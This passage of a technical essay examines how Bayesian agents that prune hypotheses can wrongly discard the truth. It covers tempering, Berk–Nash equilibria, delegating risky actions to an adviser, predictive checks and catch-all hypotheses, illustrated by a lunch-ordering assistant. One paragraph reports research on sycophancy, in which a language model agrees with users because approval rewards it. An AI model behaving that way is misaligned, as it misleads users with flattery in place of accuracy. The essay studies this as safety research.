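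When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating in the main experiment. In a second experiment, which always used all 50 inputs, SafeBayes did better even when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen attribute this unexpected result to the prior, which favored much larger effects than the data contained. When the effects were drawn from the prior itself, ordinary updating did at least as well as SafeBayes, which usually chose a learning rate of 1/2 or 1/4 and lost little by doing so.

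De Heide and colleagues found the same pattern with a prior that favours small effects, which had made ordinary updating work in the earlier experiments. With 50 data points and a curve built from waves instead of polynomials, ordinary updating fitted the noise, while an η of 0.25 gave excellent results. At η = 0.25, the posterior's combined prediction was nearly equally uncertain everywhere, like the predictions of the individual hypotheses, so the mixture no longer had an unfair advantage over them. Tempering also clearly helped on two real data sets.

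The theory behind SafeBayes is more limited than these results suggest. Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes leads to the closest hypothesis if likelihood ratios are bounded and the prior gives enough weight to that hypothesis's neighbourhood. But the theorem applies to the average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not to the latest one, which most people would use. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect this is only a limitation of the proof.

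SafeBayes would not help the tempted user. With only "health" and "taste" on the list, ordinary updating (η = 1) settles on "taste" fastest, so it gives the lowest average score among values of η up to 1. SafeBayes is meant to detect when the posterior fails to settle on a good predictor, and here the posterior settles on one quickly.

Choosing η from the data is also hard to combine with pruning. The main experiment compared 25 values of η, which required computing 25 posteriors after every observation. The comparison is informative only after the data have come in, and by then an agent pruning at η = 1 could have deleted the hypothesis that a smaller η would have kept. The simple supermartingale argument also doesn't cover an η chosen from the data, because it requires a value fixed in advance.

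### Coarsening

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, reach tempering from a different direction. They assume that some hypothesis on the list describes an idealised version of the data, and that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted copy. Instead of asking how probable each hypothesis makes the exact observations, they ask how probable it makes a data set close to them. If closeness means a small KL divergence and the designer has only a rough idea of the size of the corruption, the answer is approximately a tempered posterior with

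η = 1 ÷ (1 + *n*/α)

where *n* is the number of observations and α is a number the designer chooses (unrelated to the α in the guardrail's pruning rule). The *n* observations then count as *n* ÷ (1 + *n*/α), which never exceeds α. For example, with α at 1,250, a million observations carry slightly less weight than 1,250 ordinary ones.

Their simplest test asks whether a coin is fair. They set α = 1,250 to tolerate corruption that shifts the share of heads by about two percentage points. When 51% of the simulated flips were heads, the ordinary posterior eventually rejected fairness, while the coarsened posterior continued to favour it. At 56% heads, both rejected it. In a more realistic test, the data came from two lopsided groups, but the model assumed that every group had a symmetrical bell shape. The ordinary posterior kept adding groups as the data grew, while the coarsened one stayed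 at two.

Because the evidence is capped, some hypotheses never fall to the pruning threshold. With α at 10, the posterior of "health" for the tempted user would settle at about 2.7%, so an assistant with a 1% threshold would keep it indefinitely unless an early run of cakes removed it. The assistant would still drop "taste" for a user who follows the 80% rule, but after about 62 lunches instead of nine. This combination is attractive, but it depends on α. At α = 13 or more, the assistant eventually drops "health", and at α = 8, it usually keeps "taste" even when "taste" is false. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of their method is that the posterior is sometimes more spread out than one would like, for instance when the data are less corrupted than expected.

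### No agreed choice of η

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three methods that choose η for other purposes. Holmes and Walker choose η so that the agent expects to gain as much information as it would if the model were right. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin adjust η until 95% ranges computed from resampled data contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

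A method passed the test if its 95% range contained the closest hypothesis in 95% of simulated data sets. With mild misspecification, all four methods generally did well. In a regression where the noise depended strongly on one of the inputs, only Syring and Martin's method reached 95%, and SafeBayes and the other two often fell far short. Heavy-tailed noise caused much less trouble. In a medical example with yes-or-no outcomes, every method did badly once the model was wrong enough.

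Martin helped design the method that performed best, and the test measures what that method was built to achieve, as Wu and Martin acknowledge. The method also has no formal proof. The comparison is still useful because, in the regressions, the choice of method changed the width of the range around the central estimate but hardly changed that estimate's error. A better η would improve the assistant's measure of its uncertainty about the best-fitting salad rate, but for the tempted user that rate would still belong to the wrong values.

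Some methods choose a different η as the data grow. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) simulates a regression whose model leaves out an input that matters, and tunes η on up to 5,000 observations. SafeBayes settles near a constant η. Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the posterior's combined prediction of each observation from all the others, chooses an η that shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, so the total weight of the evidence stays about the same however many observations arrive.

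The likely reason is that the model assumed too little noise. The missing input doubled the real noise, and the combined prediction could be uncertain enough only if the posterior stayed spread over quite different hypotheses, so the method kept it spread. Ray and colleagues prove for one class of models that when the power η shrinks at this rate, the posterior need not concentrate on any hypothesis, even if the true one is on the list. Miller and Dunson's formula deliberately shrinks η at the same rate, but a designer chooses its cap, whereas cross-validation produces a cap without anyone choosing it.

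The methods disagreed in another way on real data. Ray and colleagues applied them to samples from a 1988 wage survey of 28,155 American men, using three versions of a wage model. SafeBayes, which can't go above 1, chose powers close to 1. Bayesian cross-validation chose an effectively infinite power for all three versions, which puts the whole posterior on the best-fitting hypothesis. A pruning agent that used that power would keep only that hypothesis.

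A single η also can't fix every kind of overconfidence. If a user repeats the same lunch all week but chooses each dinner afresh, an η of 1/5 is right for the lunches but throws away four-fifths of the information in the dinners. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, stretch and shift the posterior after updating so that in large samples the result no longer depends on η. In their test, the corrected ranges stayed stable as η varied over several orders of magnitude, while the uncorrected ones changed markedly. But the correction needs quantities that vary continuously, like a salad rate. It can't be applied when the only hypotheses are "health" and "taste", because there are no values between them.

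Choosing a very small η to be safe keeps bad hypotheses on the list. At a constant η of 0.01, the assistant would need about 860 lunches to drop "taste" for a user who follows the 80% rule. If the total evidence is capped at ten lunches' worth, a rival has to lose at least 0.46 in log-likelihood per lunch, on average, before its posterior can settle below 1%, and the assistant will normally never drop a rival that loses less. If a guardrail blocks every action that is harmful under any plausible hypothesis, a hypothesis that wrongly classes harmless actions as harmful would keep them blocked, and more data would not remove it from the list.

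## When the agent's own choices decide what it learns

So far the assistant has mostly watched the user choose. Suppose a health-minded user chooses cake the first three times, and the assistant then starts ordering lunch itself, learning only from whether the user finishes the meal. Both kinds of user finish a slice of cake 90% of the time. A health-minded user also finishes a salad 90% of the time, but a taste-minded user does so only 40% of the time. The assistant therefore gets good evidence about the user's values when it orders salad, but none when it orders cake.

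As before, salad is the better order only if the probability of "health" is above 37.5%. It is 2.3%, so the assistant orders cake. Both hypotheses predict the same thing about cake, so the probability of "health" is still 2.3% a year later. Ordering salad could reveal the mistake, but the assistant would do so only if it already thought "health" was much more likely.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward gets stuck here whether or not it prunes. Pruning matters for agents that sometimes act on a less likely hypothesis. In Thompson sampling, a common method, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior each time and acts as if it were true. An assistant using this method would order salad at 2.3% of lunches, so the first salad would come after about 44 lunches on average. Each finished salad multiplies the odds of "health" by 2.25, so five in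 a row would make it the most likely hypothesis again. If the user finished every salad, the fifth would arrive after about 81 lunches on average. If Occam's window had deleted "health" after the three cakes, the assistant would never order salad.

The agent uses its plausible set to choose actions and questions, and the resulting data determine which hypotheses stay in the set. If the agent discards the true hypothesis, it may then not run the experiments that would have revealed the mistake. This loop doesn't make the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis in the first place, because a rival's likelihood ratio against the truth averages at most 1 whatever action the agent takes.

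### When the survivors agree

Agents that ask for help only when their plausible hypotheses disagree have the same problem. Suppose the truth is "health, but tempted", and the only hypotheses left after pruning are "taste" and "taste, but dieting". These predict different numbers of salads, but both imply that the user would rather have cake, so an assistant that asks what to order only when its hypotheses imply different orders will never ask. Robots that choose questions based on where their sampled hypotheses differ also have this problem.

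*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses a Thompson sampler with two actions and two hypotheses, both of which may be wrong. If both hypotheses recommend the same action, the agent takes it forever. Its posterior still changes, usually settling on whichever hypothesis better predicts the results of that action. The agent can therefore become more certain while it keeps taking the worse action and losing the same amount each round.

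### Berk–Nash equilibrium

When data arrive regardless of what the agent does, the posterior settles on the closest hypothesis. When the agent's actions shape the data, which hypothesis is closest depends on those actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the resting points of this process. For a single agent that takes each action *a* a share σ(*a*) of the time, they weight the KL divergence of a hypothesis *h* by those shares:

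K(σ, *h*) = sum over all actions *a* of σ(*a*) × KL divergence of *h* from the true source when the agent takes *a*

A pattern of actions σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

- every action in the pattern is optimal given the belief
- the belief gives all its probability to hypotheses with the smallest K(σ, *h*)

An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so the second condition doesn't limit how wrong the agent can be about it. For the health-minded user, always ordering salad is an equilibrium, supported by a belief in "health", and so is always ordering cake, supported by a belief in "taste". Esponda and Pouzo prove that under their assumptions at least one equilibrium exists, and that if behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium.

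The agent does not always settle on a single action, as in their example of a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller assumes that sales follow a straight line, *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both points has *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, which the seller considers impossible.

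If the seller always charged 2, the best-fitting line would be *a* = 40 and *b* = 3. That line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for earnings of 100, so the seller would want to switch to it. If the seller always charged 10, every best-fitting line would make the low price look better. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the other, and believes that *a* is 40, that *b* is 10/3, and that both prices earn about 67.

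This seller is wrong about results it sees regularly, since the line predicts sales of 6.7 at the high price and the actual average is 2. The assistant that orders only cake, by contrast, predicts its results perfectly. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which an agent's beliefs exactly match what it observes from the actions it takes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) contrasts this with a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which requires only the best available fit, even if that fit is poor.

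### Locking in or switching forever

Dai and colleagues also analyze the case where the two hypotheses lead the agent to choose different actions. If each hypothesis predicts better than the other when the agent acts on it, the agent eventually commits to one of them, and chance events early on determine which. If one hypothesis predicts better under both actions, the agent commits to that one. If each predicts worse than the other when the agent acts on it, the posterior never settles.

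They illustrate the last case with a seller who has one hypothesis of high demand and one of low demand, both of which underestimate how much buyers care about price. When high demand seems more likely, the seller charges a high price, but sales are lower than either hypothesis predicts, which favours low demand. The seller then charges a low price and sells more than either predicts, which favours high demand, so the seller switches back and forth forever.

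Pruning would end the switching but would not correct the error. Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior keeps returning to every part of the range between 0 and 1, so it eventually falls below any fixed threshold. A seller who prunes would then delete one hypothesis and always charge the other's price, even though sales at that price would keep favouring the deleted hypothesis.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk–Nash theory to language models. In their account of sycophancy, a model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy agrees with the user, receives approval, and treats the approval as evidence that agreeing was right. Depending on the rewards, this behaviour is either stable or part of a cycle. They report that six model families showed the predicted patterns of behaviour. This supports their account only indirectly at best, because it doesn't establish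 what the models believe or whether they hold anything like a list of hypotheses.

They propose designing the agent so that it cannot represent the hypotheses that would justify unsafe behaviour. This amounts to giving those hypotheses a prior of zero, which would prevent the trap they describe, but the agent could never come to believe one of them, even if it were true.

### Which wrong hypotheses survive competition

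Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, use a mathematical model of a large population to test whether a wrong list of hypotheses loses out once better hypotheses are available. Each generation learns from the results of the previous one, and lists that lead to better results become more common. A few "mutants" then adopt a longer list.

A longer list can displace the old one if it leads the mutants to a better action, or if their actions produce data that correct everyone else's beliefs. Neither has to happen in a self-confirming equilibrium, so such an equilibrium can survive every mutation, including one that adds the truth. If somebody put "health" back on the assistant's list at 1%, the assistant would keep ordering cake and "health" would stay at 1%. Restoring a pruned hypothesis is therefore not always enough, because the agent may also have to act differently.

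A list that fits the data better can even make behaviour worse. In one of their examples, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 and pay a higher tax rate above a certain income. The best choice is 4, which is worth about 2.80 after tax and the cost of the effort. The workers wrongly think the tax is a fixed percentage, so they choose 5, worth about 2.60. The mutants allow for a rate that rises smoothly with income, but all their data come from people who chose 5 and have incomes close to the threshold. They conclude that the rate rises steeply everywhere and choose 3, worth about 2.50.

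*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a single agent that uses one model at a time and switches when a rival's likelihood exceeds the current model's by a large enough factor, much as Occam's window would. A wrong model can survive against every possible rival, including the true one, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent has some chance of settling into. The agent must also start out nearly convinced of the equilibrium belief, because otherwise some rival would make it switch.

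Ba applies this to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market, so they never see the returns that would change their minds, while extreme optimists invest and gradually learn the truth. Errors that lead an agent to avoid something are therefore more likely to last than errors that lead it to try something.

An agent could also act more cautiously when its hypotheses fit badly. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) models an agent that is concerned that the true model is missing from its list, and that hedges less when its models explain past observations well. Such an agent can cycle between caution and confidence. This approach would probably not help the assistant that orders only cake very much, because the hypothesis "taste" explains every lunch it observes.

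### Actions that cannot be undone

The agent could get out of the loop by occasionally ordering salad. This is harmless, but it would be reckless to test a nut cake the same way on someone who might have an allergy.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which before choosing. No agent can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from any mistake, so they can try everything.

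Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state that does permanent damage a trap, and allows the agent to hand individual decisions to an adviser. The adviser must be "sane", meaning that they never enter a trap and that in every situation they have a probability above some ε of taking an optimal action. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent starts with *N* equally likely hypotheses and works in intervals of fixed length:

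1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the plan that is best under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any surviving hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action in the current state. If so, it delegates the decision.
3. It updates on what happened, including what the adviser did, and permanently discards every hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold η.

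Suppose the assistant wants to order the nut cake, but one surviving hypothesis is that the user has a nut allergy. A sane adviser would never order that cake for an allergic user, so the assistant delegates the choice to the adviser to get evidence without taking the risk itself. If the adviser orders the cake, the probability of the allergy hypothesis drops to zero. If the adviser repeatedly orders something else, the allergy becomes more likely.

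Kosoy's agent, like other cautious agents, prunes so that it can take calculated risks. The chance of ever discarding the correct hypothesis is at most η(*N* − 1), and the expected number of delegations is at most roughly proportional to ln *N* ÷ (ηε). With ten hypotheses, a threshold η of 0.1% and an ε of 10%, the risk is at most 0.9%, but ln *N* ÷ (ηε) is about 23,000. Halving the threshold halves the bound on the risk and doubles the bound on the delegations. Kosoy lowers η as the agent plans further ahead, halving it when the horizon is 16 times as long.

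This works only if the correct pair of environment and adviser is on the list. Otherwise the agent may order the nut cake without asking.

Other work on asking a mentor for help does not use such a list. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. The 2025 paper shows that an agent can also approach the mentor's level of reward while asking less and less often, even if it never sees the same situation twice. This result assumes the agent can recognise similar situations and transfer what it has learned between them.

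That guarantee is weak when situations differ in many ways. The bound on total loss after *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, the bound on the average loss per step shrinks by only about 47% over the first million steps.

### Eliminating environments and actions

Reinforcement-learning theory has its own versions of pruning. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that discards any environment whose likelihood falls below a fraction *z* of the highest likelihood. The agent then acts as if it were in the surviving environment where it could expect the most reward. If the true environment is on a list of *M*, the agent eventually acts almost optimally with probability at least 1 − *z*(*M* − 1). As with other safe thresholds, *z*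 must therefore shrink as the list grows to maintain the same guarantee.

Optimism breaks the loop because the agent tests the most attractive possibility instead of avoiding it. In deterministic environments, the agent either gets the reward the hypothesis predicts, which is at least as high as the best possible in the true environment, or finds out that the hypothesis is false. Ba's optimistic investors have this advantage, but an optimistic agent would also enter a trap that looked attractive.

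Other algorithms eliminate actions. They compute a range of plausible payoffs for each action and drop any action whose highest plausible payoff is below another's lowest. The best action survives as long as the ranges contain the true payoffs, and proofs that they do usually assume that the model is correct. Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021) use this rule in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits*, where there are infinitely many actions and similar actions have similar payoffs. The agent eventually stops taking bad actions if its assumption about similarity is right, but otherwise it may eliminate the best action early on, and in principle could eliminate every action. They note that a method that never eliminates anything may cope better with such errors, although it keeps returning to bad actions.

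The loss from using a wrong model depends on where the model is wrong. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) considers models in which an action's payoff is a weighted sum of its features. If the model's error shrinks to zero as actions approach the best one, elimination keeps the best action with high probability and the average loss tends to zero. If the error can instead reach some fixed amount for any action, the guarantee allows a loss proportional to that amount in every round.

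*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) shows that if an agent eliminates the best action because its model is slightly wrong, the action that displaced it is still nearly as good. Each stage of elimination adds a loss at most proportional to the model's error, and a million rounds involve at most 20 stages.

That reassurance depends on the agent caring about the same payoff it predicts, so that a small error in prediction means a small loss. Hypotheses about values don't meet this condition. "Taste, but dieting" and "health, but tempted" predict exactly the same lunch choices, yet an agent that kept the wrong one would order the opposite lunch from an agent that kept the right one.

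## Noticing and undoing a wrong elimination

The assistant prunes "health" for the tempted user after about 13 lunches. The posterior of "taste" then rises to exactly 1, however well or badly "taste" predicted the lunches. The 99% posterior just before the pruning was no better as a warning of a wrong elimination, because it meant only that "health" had predicted the lunches much worse than "taste" had.

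### Testing the survivor on its own

To notice the mistake, the assistant needs an absolute test, which compares a hypothesis with the data instead of with its rivals. Bayesian statisticians usually use a posterior predictive check. The assistant draws a hypothesis from its posterior, simulates a record as long as the real one, and repeats this many times. It then checks how unusual the real record is among the simulated ones on a chosen measure, such as the number of salads. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) traces the idea to papers from 1967 and 1984 and credits Gelman, Meng and Stern with developing it more fully in 1996.

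Suppose the tempted user has eaten five salads in the 13 lunches. With "taste" as the only remaining hypothesis, every simulated user has a 30% chance of picking salad at each lunch, and about 35% of them eat five or more salads, so the check doesn't detect a problem.

The tempted user really picks salad 40% of the time, so the gap of ten percentage points will show eventually. After *n* lunches, the standard error of the salad rate under "taste" is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ *n*), or 0.458 ÷ √*n*. The gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for suspicion, when

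*n* = (2 × 0.458 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 84

By then "health" has been gone for about 70 lunches. Even after 84 lunches, the chance that a given user's record has crossed the threshold is about one half, and it takes about 240 lunches to reach 90%.

The two numbers differ so much because they depend on how far each hypothesis's predictions are from the user's behaviour. The KL divergence is 0.38 for "health", so the assistant eliminates it quickly, but only 0.023 for "taste", so the assistant is slow to notice that "taste" is wrong. The closer a surviving wrong hypothesis's predictions are to those of the true one, the longer the mistake takes to detect.

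Tempering could delay the pruning until the check can work, but η would have to be near 0.15. At that setting, the assistant would need about 57 lunches instead of nine to reach odds of 99 to 1 for a user who follows the 80% rule. An archive would avoid this delay because the assistant could restore "health" after a failed check, but the assistant would recommend cake until then.

### What a check can miss

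A check finds only the kind of misfit it measures. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) ties the power of one such check to the test functions that the analyst chooses. Suppose the user who eats the same dish all week chooses salad in 30% of weeks. In the long run, their salad rate fits "taste" perfectly. But under "taste", lunches are independent, so it predicts about ten switches between salad and cake from one lunch to the next over five weeks, while this user can switch at most four times.

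A well-chosen measure can also save a lot of time. If the tempted user picked salad on 70% of Mondays and about a third of other days, a check on Mondays alone would reach two standard errors after five or six weeks. But the designer would have to think of checking Mondays, and a designer who tries every pattern will get false alarms. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

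Flexible models pass predictive checks too easily. If the assistant estimated the salad rate from the lunches and then checked that rate against the same lunches, nearly any user would seem to fit. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that the standard check uses the same data for fitting and testing, while a version that tests on new data has the right false-alarm rate under standard conditions. A pruned posterior often looks like one that has wrongly collapsed onto the single best-fitting value, and *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) adds that such a collapsed posterior might pass perfectly.

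A failed check doesn't identify the error either. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the cause could be a bad model or a bad calculation of the posterior. According to *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025), the failure may give little guidance on how to build a better model.

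People can sometimes supply that guidance. Fuchs cites Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi's study of how income relates to voting in different American states. They began with a model in which only the baseline Republican vote varied by state, and found that it didn't fit. They then let the effect of income vary by state too, and later let it rise and fall within a state. They used Bayes' rule to fit each model, but they had to notice the misfit and think of the next model themselves.

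### A robot that doubts its list

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) builds an absolute test into the learning. The robot infers both what the person wants and β, the reliability of the person's choices. If the person's behaviour looks almost random under every hypothesis, β is low for all of them, and the robot concludes that the person probably cares about something missing from its list.

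In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Its hypotheses were 19 ways of weighting these three concerns, and it considered nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When people tried to protect the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right hypothesis a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot couldn't represent, the posterior spread over all the hypotheses at the lowest values of β.

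The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some routes that avoided the person's body now also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

The researchers also tested physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. A much harder push suggests that the person was aiming at something else, so the robot learns less from it.

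Another 12 people then corrected the robot in four tasks. In two, the cup was too high above the table, and in the other two it was tilted. The robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference when the feature was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β.

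This protects what the robot already believes, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing value from a wrong model of how people act. The lunch assistant would have this trouble, since "taste" can match the tempted user's 40% if β falls from about 1.4 to 0.7, and a drop of that size would hardly signal a problem.

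### Asking about what the person neglected

Two papers from 2026 go further and have the robot ask the person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who demonstrates carrying a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances. The person may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to the distance. The demonstrations are equally likely under both explanations. The robot flags features that vary more than expected if the person had been paying attention to them, names those features, and asks for new demonstrations.

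In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible results. The reward got worse by 0.018 when people gave demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot's current behaviour. The effect is small, and the explanation always named the right feature.

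The later system from Merker and colleagues comes closer to reversing an elimination. The robot resets its beliefs about the features the person taught badly to a flat prior and keeps its conclusions about the rest. It then asks the person to choose between pairs of motions that differ in the uncertain features. In simulation, this beat ordinary preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, and by 30.8% in the most favourable case.

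If the robot wrongly flags a feature that the person taught well, the reset discards good evidence and the robot has to learn that feature again. The study with people didn't test this risk because the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis. Both systems also need the relevant feature to be among the candidates from the start.

### Catch-all hypotheses

An agent can reserve some probability for "none of the above", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis. Its main difficulty, as Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) describe in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, is that nobody knows what probability an unformulated hypothesis gives to the data. Without that likelihood, the agent can't use Bayes' rule to update the catch-all's probability.

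A designer can invent a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis. Suppose the assistant's catch-all is that the user picks salad at some fixed rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Give it a prior of 10%, and "health" and "taste" 45% each. After five salads in 13 lunches, "health" falls below 1%, but the catch-all is still at about 8%. With the tempted user, the catch-all overtakes "taste" after about 170 lunches.

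At that point the assistant knows that its named hypotheses are probably wrong and that the user picks salad about 40% of the time. It still doesn't know what to order, because the catch-all hypothesis predicts lunches without attributing any values to the user. The assistant can use the catch-all as a signal to ask for help, but not as a substitute for the "health" hypothesis.

### Resurrecting a dead hypothesis

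The physicist E. T. Jaynes described how ordinary updating can bring back an improbable hypothesis. In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, a robot considers two hypotheses about a batch of widgets, that one in three is bad and that one in six is. It tests 50 widgets and all of them are bad. The robot becomes almost certain that one in three is bad, with odds of about 10¹⁴ to 1, even though that hypothesis gives 50 bad widgets in a row a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. A person would reject both hypotheses and suspect that the machine that made the widgets had broken.

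Jaynes's explanation is that people keep other hypotheses in the back of their minds, at probabilities too low to notice until something very surprising happens. Suppose the robot had given a prior of one in a million to the hypothesis that 99% of the widgets are bad. Each bad widget makes this hypothesis almost three times as probable relative to the hypothesis that one in three is bad, which started at about 9%. At the eleventh bad widget, it becomes the more probable of the two. Jaynes called this the resurrection of dead hypotheses.

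This works only if the hypothesis was not eliminated completely, so it fails if the agent pruned it without a floor or an archive. It also works much faster with strong evidence than with a small, steady discrepancy. If "health, but tempted" started out a million times less probable than "taste", it would take about 610 of the tempted user's lunches to make the two equally probable.

Surprising data may also revive the wrong hypothesis. Jaynes discusses experiments that seem to demonstrate telepathy. Fraud explains the results just as well, and most readers give it a higher prior, so striking results make them believe in fraud. Similarly, if the assistant gave "taste, but dieting" a higher prior than "health, but tempted", the extra salads would make both more probable, but the dieting hypothesis would remain the more probable of the two.

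### Adding a hypothesis later

Bayes' rule can't add a missing hypothesis or restore a deleted one, but a larger system built around it can, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out. Some recent AI agents have such a system. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes monitors that expand an agent's set of hypotheses when the evidence suggests something outside that set. The agent in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) stores all its experiments and tests each new hypothesis against the whole record.

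An agent that adds a new hypothesis must give it a probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, call their approach to this open-minded Bayesianism. In its main version, the agent takes the new hypothesis's prior from the catch-all's share and scores the hypothesis on the old data as if it had always been there. The odds between the old hypotheses don't change. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes the same feature in what Lindley called extending the conversation.

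Suppose the tempted user has eaten 20 salads in 50 lunches, and "taste" is the only hypothesis left. Someone proposes "health, but tempted" and gives it a prior of 10%. The record of those lunches is about 3 times as likely under the new hypothesis as under "taste", so its probability after counting them is about 26%.

Scoring new hypotheses on old data has a serious weakness, because people invent hypotheses after seeing the data. After ten flips of a fair coin, someone might propose that those exact ten results were bound to happen. This hypothesis gives the results a probability of 1, while the true hypothesis gives them 1/1,024, so even if the new hypothesis has a prior of 0.1%, its posterior is about 50%. It can then predict the next flip badly. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that if such hypotheses keep arriving, the agent's predictions may never settle on the true probabilities, even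 if the true hypothesis is on its list and the total prior available to new hypotheses is limited to a fixed amount.

Their solution is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the agent itself did, so its posterior on arrival equals its prior. Together with the limit on total prior, this restores convergence. Once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the agent's probabilities for the next observation approach the true ones with probability 1, however many false hypotheses arrive later.

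This protection also puts good new hypotheses at a disadvantage. "Health, but tempted" would enter at 10% instead of 26%, and would need about 97 more lunches instead of about 47 to catch up with "taste". The proof covers only predictions of the next observation, and Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open whether it extends to longer forecasts. They also say nothing about where new hypotheses come from or when an agent should start looking for one.

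*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) avoids the problem in theory by using Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable hypothesis from the start. A hypothesis that spells out ten coin flips needs about ten extra bits, so its prior is about 1,024 times smaller, which cancels its advantage from fitting the flips exactly. The agent can then safely use old evidence, but no real agent could keep track of every computable hypothesis.

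### Changing paradigm after a surprise

In 2012 the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule for abandoning a belief that has failed badly. The agent acts on one main belief, its paradigm, but also keeps weights for several alternatives. If the paradigm gave the latest news a probability above some threshold, the agent updates the paradigm by Bayes' rule. Otherwise it uses the news to update the weights, adopts whichever paradigm now has the highest weight, and updates that one by Bayes' rule.

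Unlike Occam's window, this rule can catch a paradigm that predicts badly even when its rivals have predicted worse. Whether it triggers a change depends on what counts as news. If the assistant considers one lunch at a time, "taste" never gives an observation a probability below 30%, so a threshold of 5% will never trigger a change. If it considers the exact sequence of 13 lunches, "taste" gives a record with five salads a probability of about 0.00014, which would trigger a change although the record is ordinary. The assistant would do better to use a summary, such as the number of salads, but then it has to wait 84 lunches, as with a predictive check. The agent must also have kept some weight on the alternative, because it can't adopt a paradigm it has deleted.

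### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that grew out of Kosoy's research programme, is meant to make wrong eliminations less likely by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent judges each action by its worst expected result across the set.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and a very good predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins 1.10 dollars and a wrong one loses 1 dollar. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance and expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega picks a question Bob would get wrong whenever there is one, which is three times out of four, so Bob loses 47.5 cents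 per bet on average. Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that leaves open how Omega chooses. She declines because any bet loses money in the worst case.

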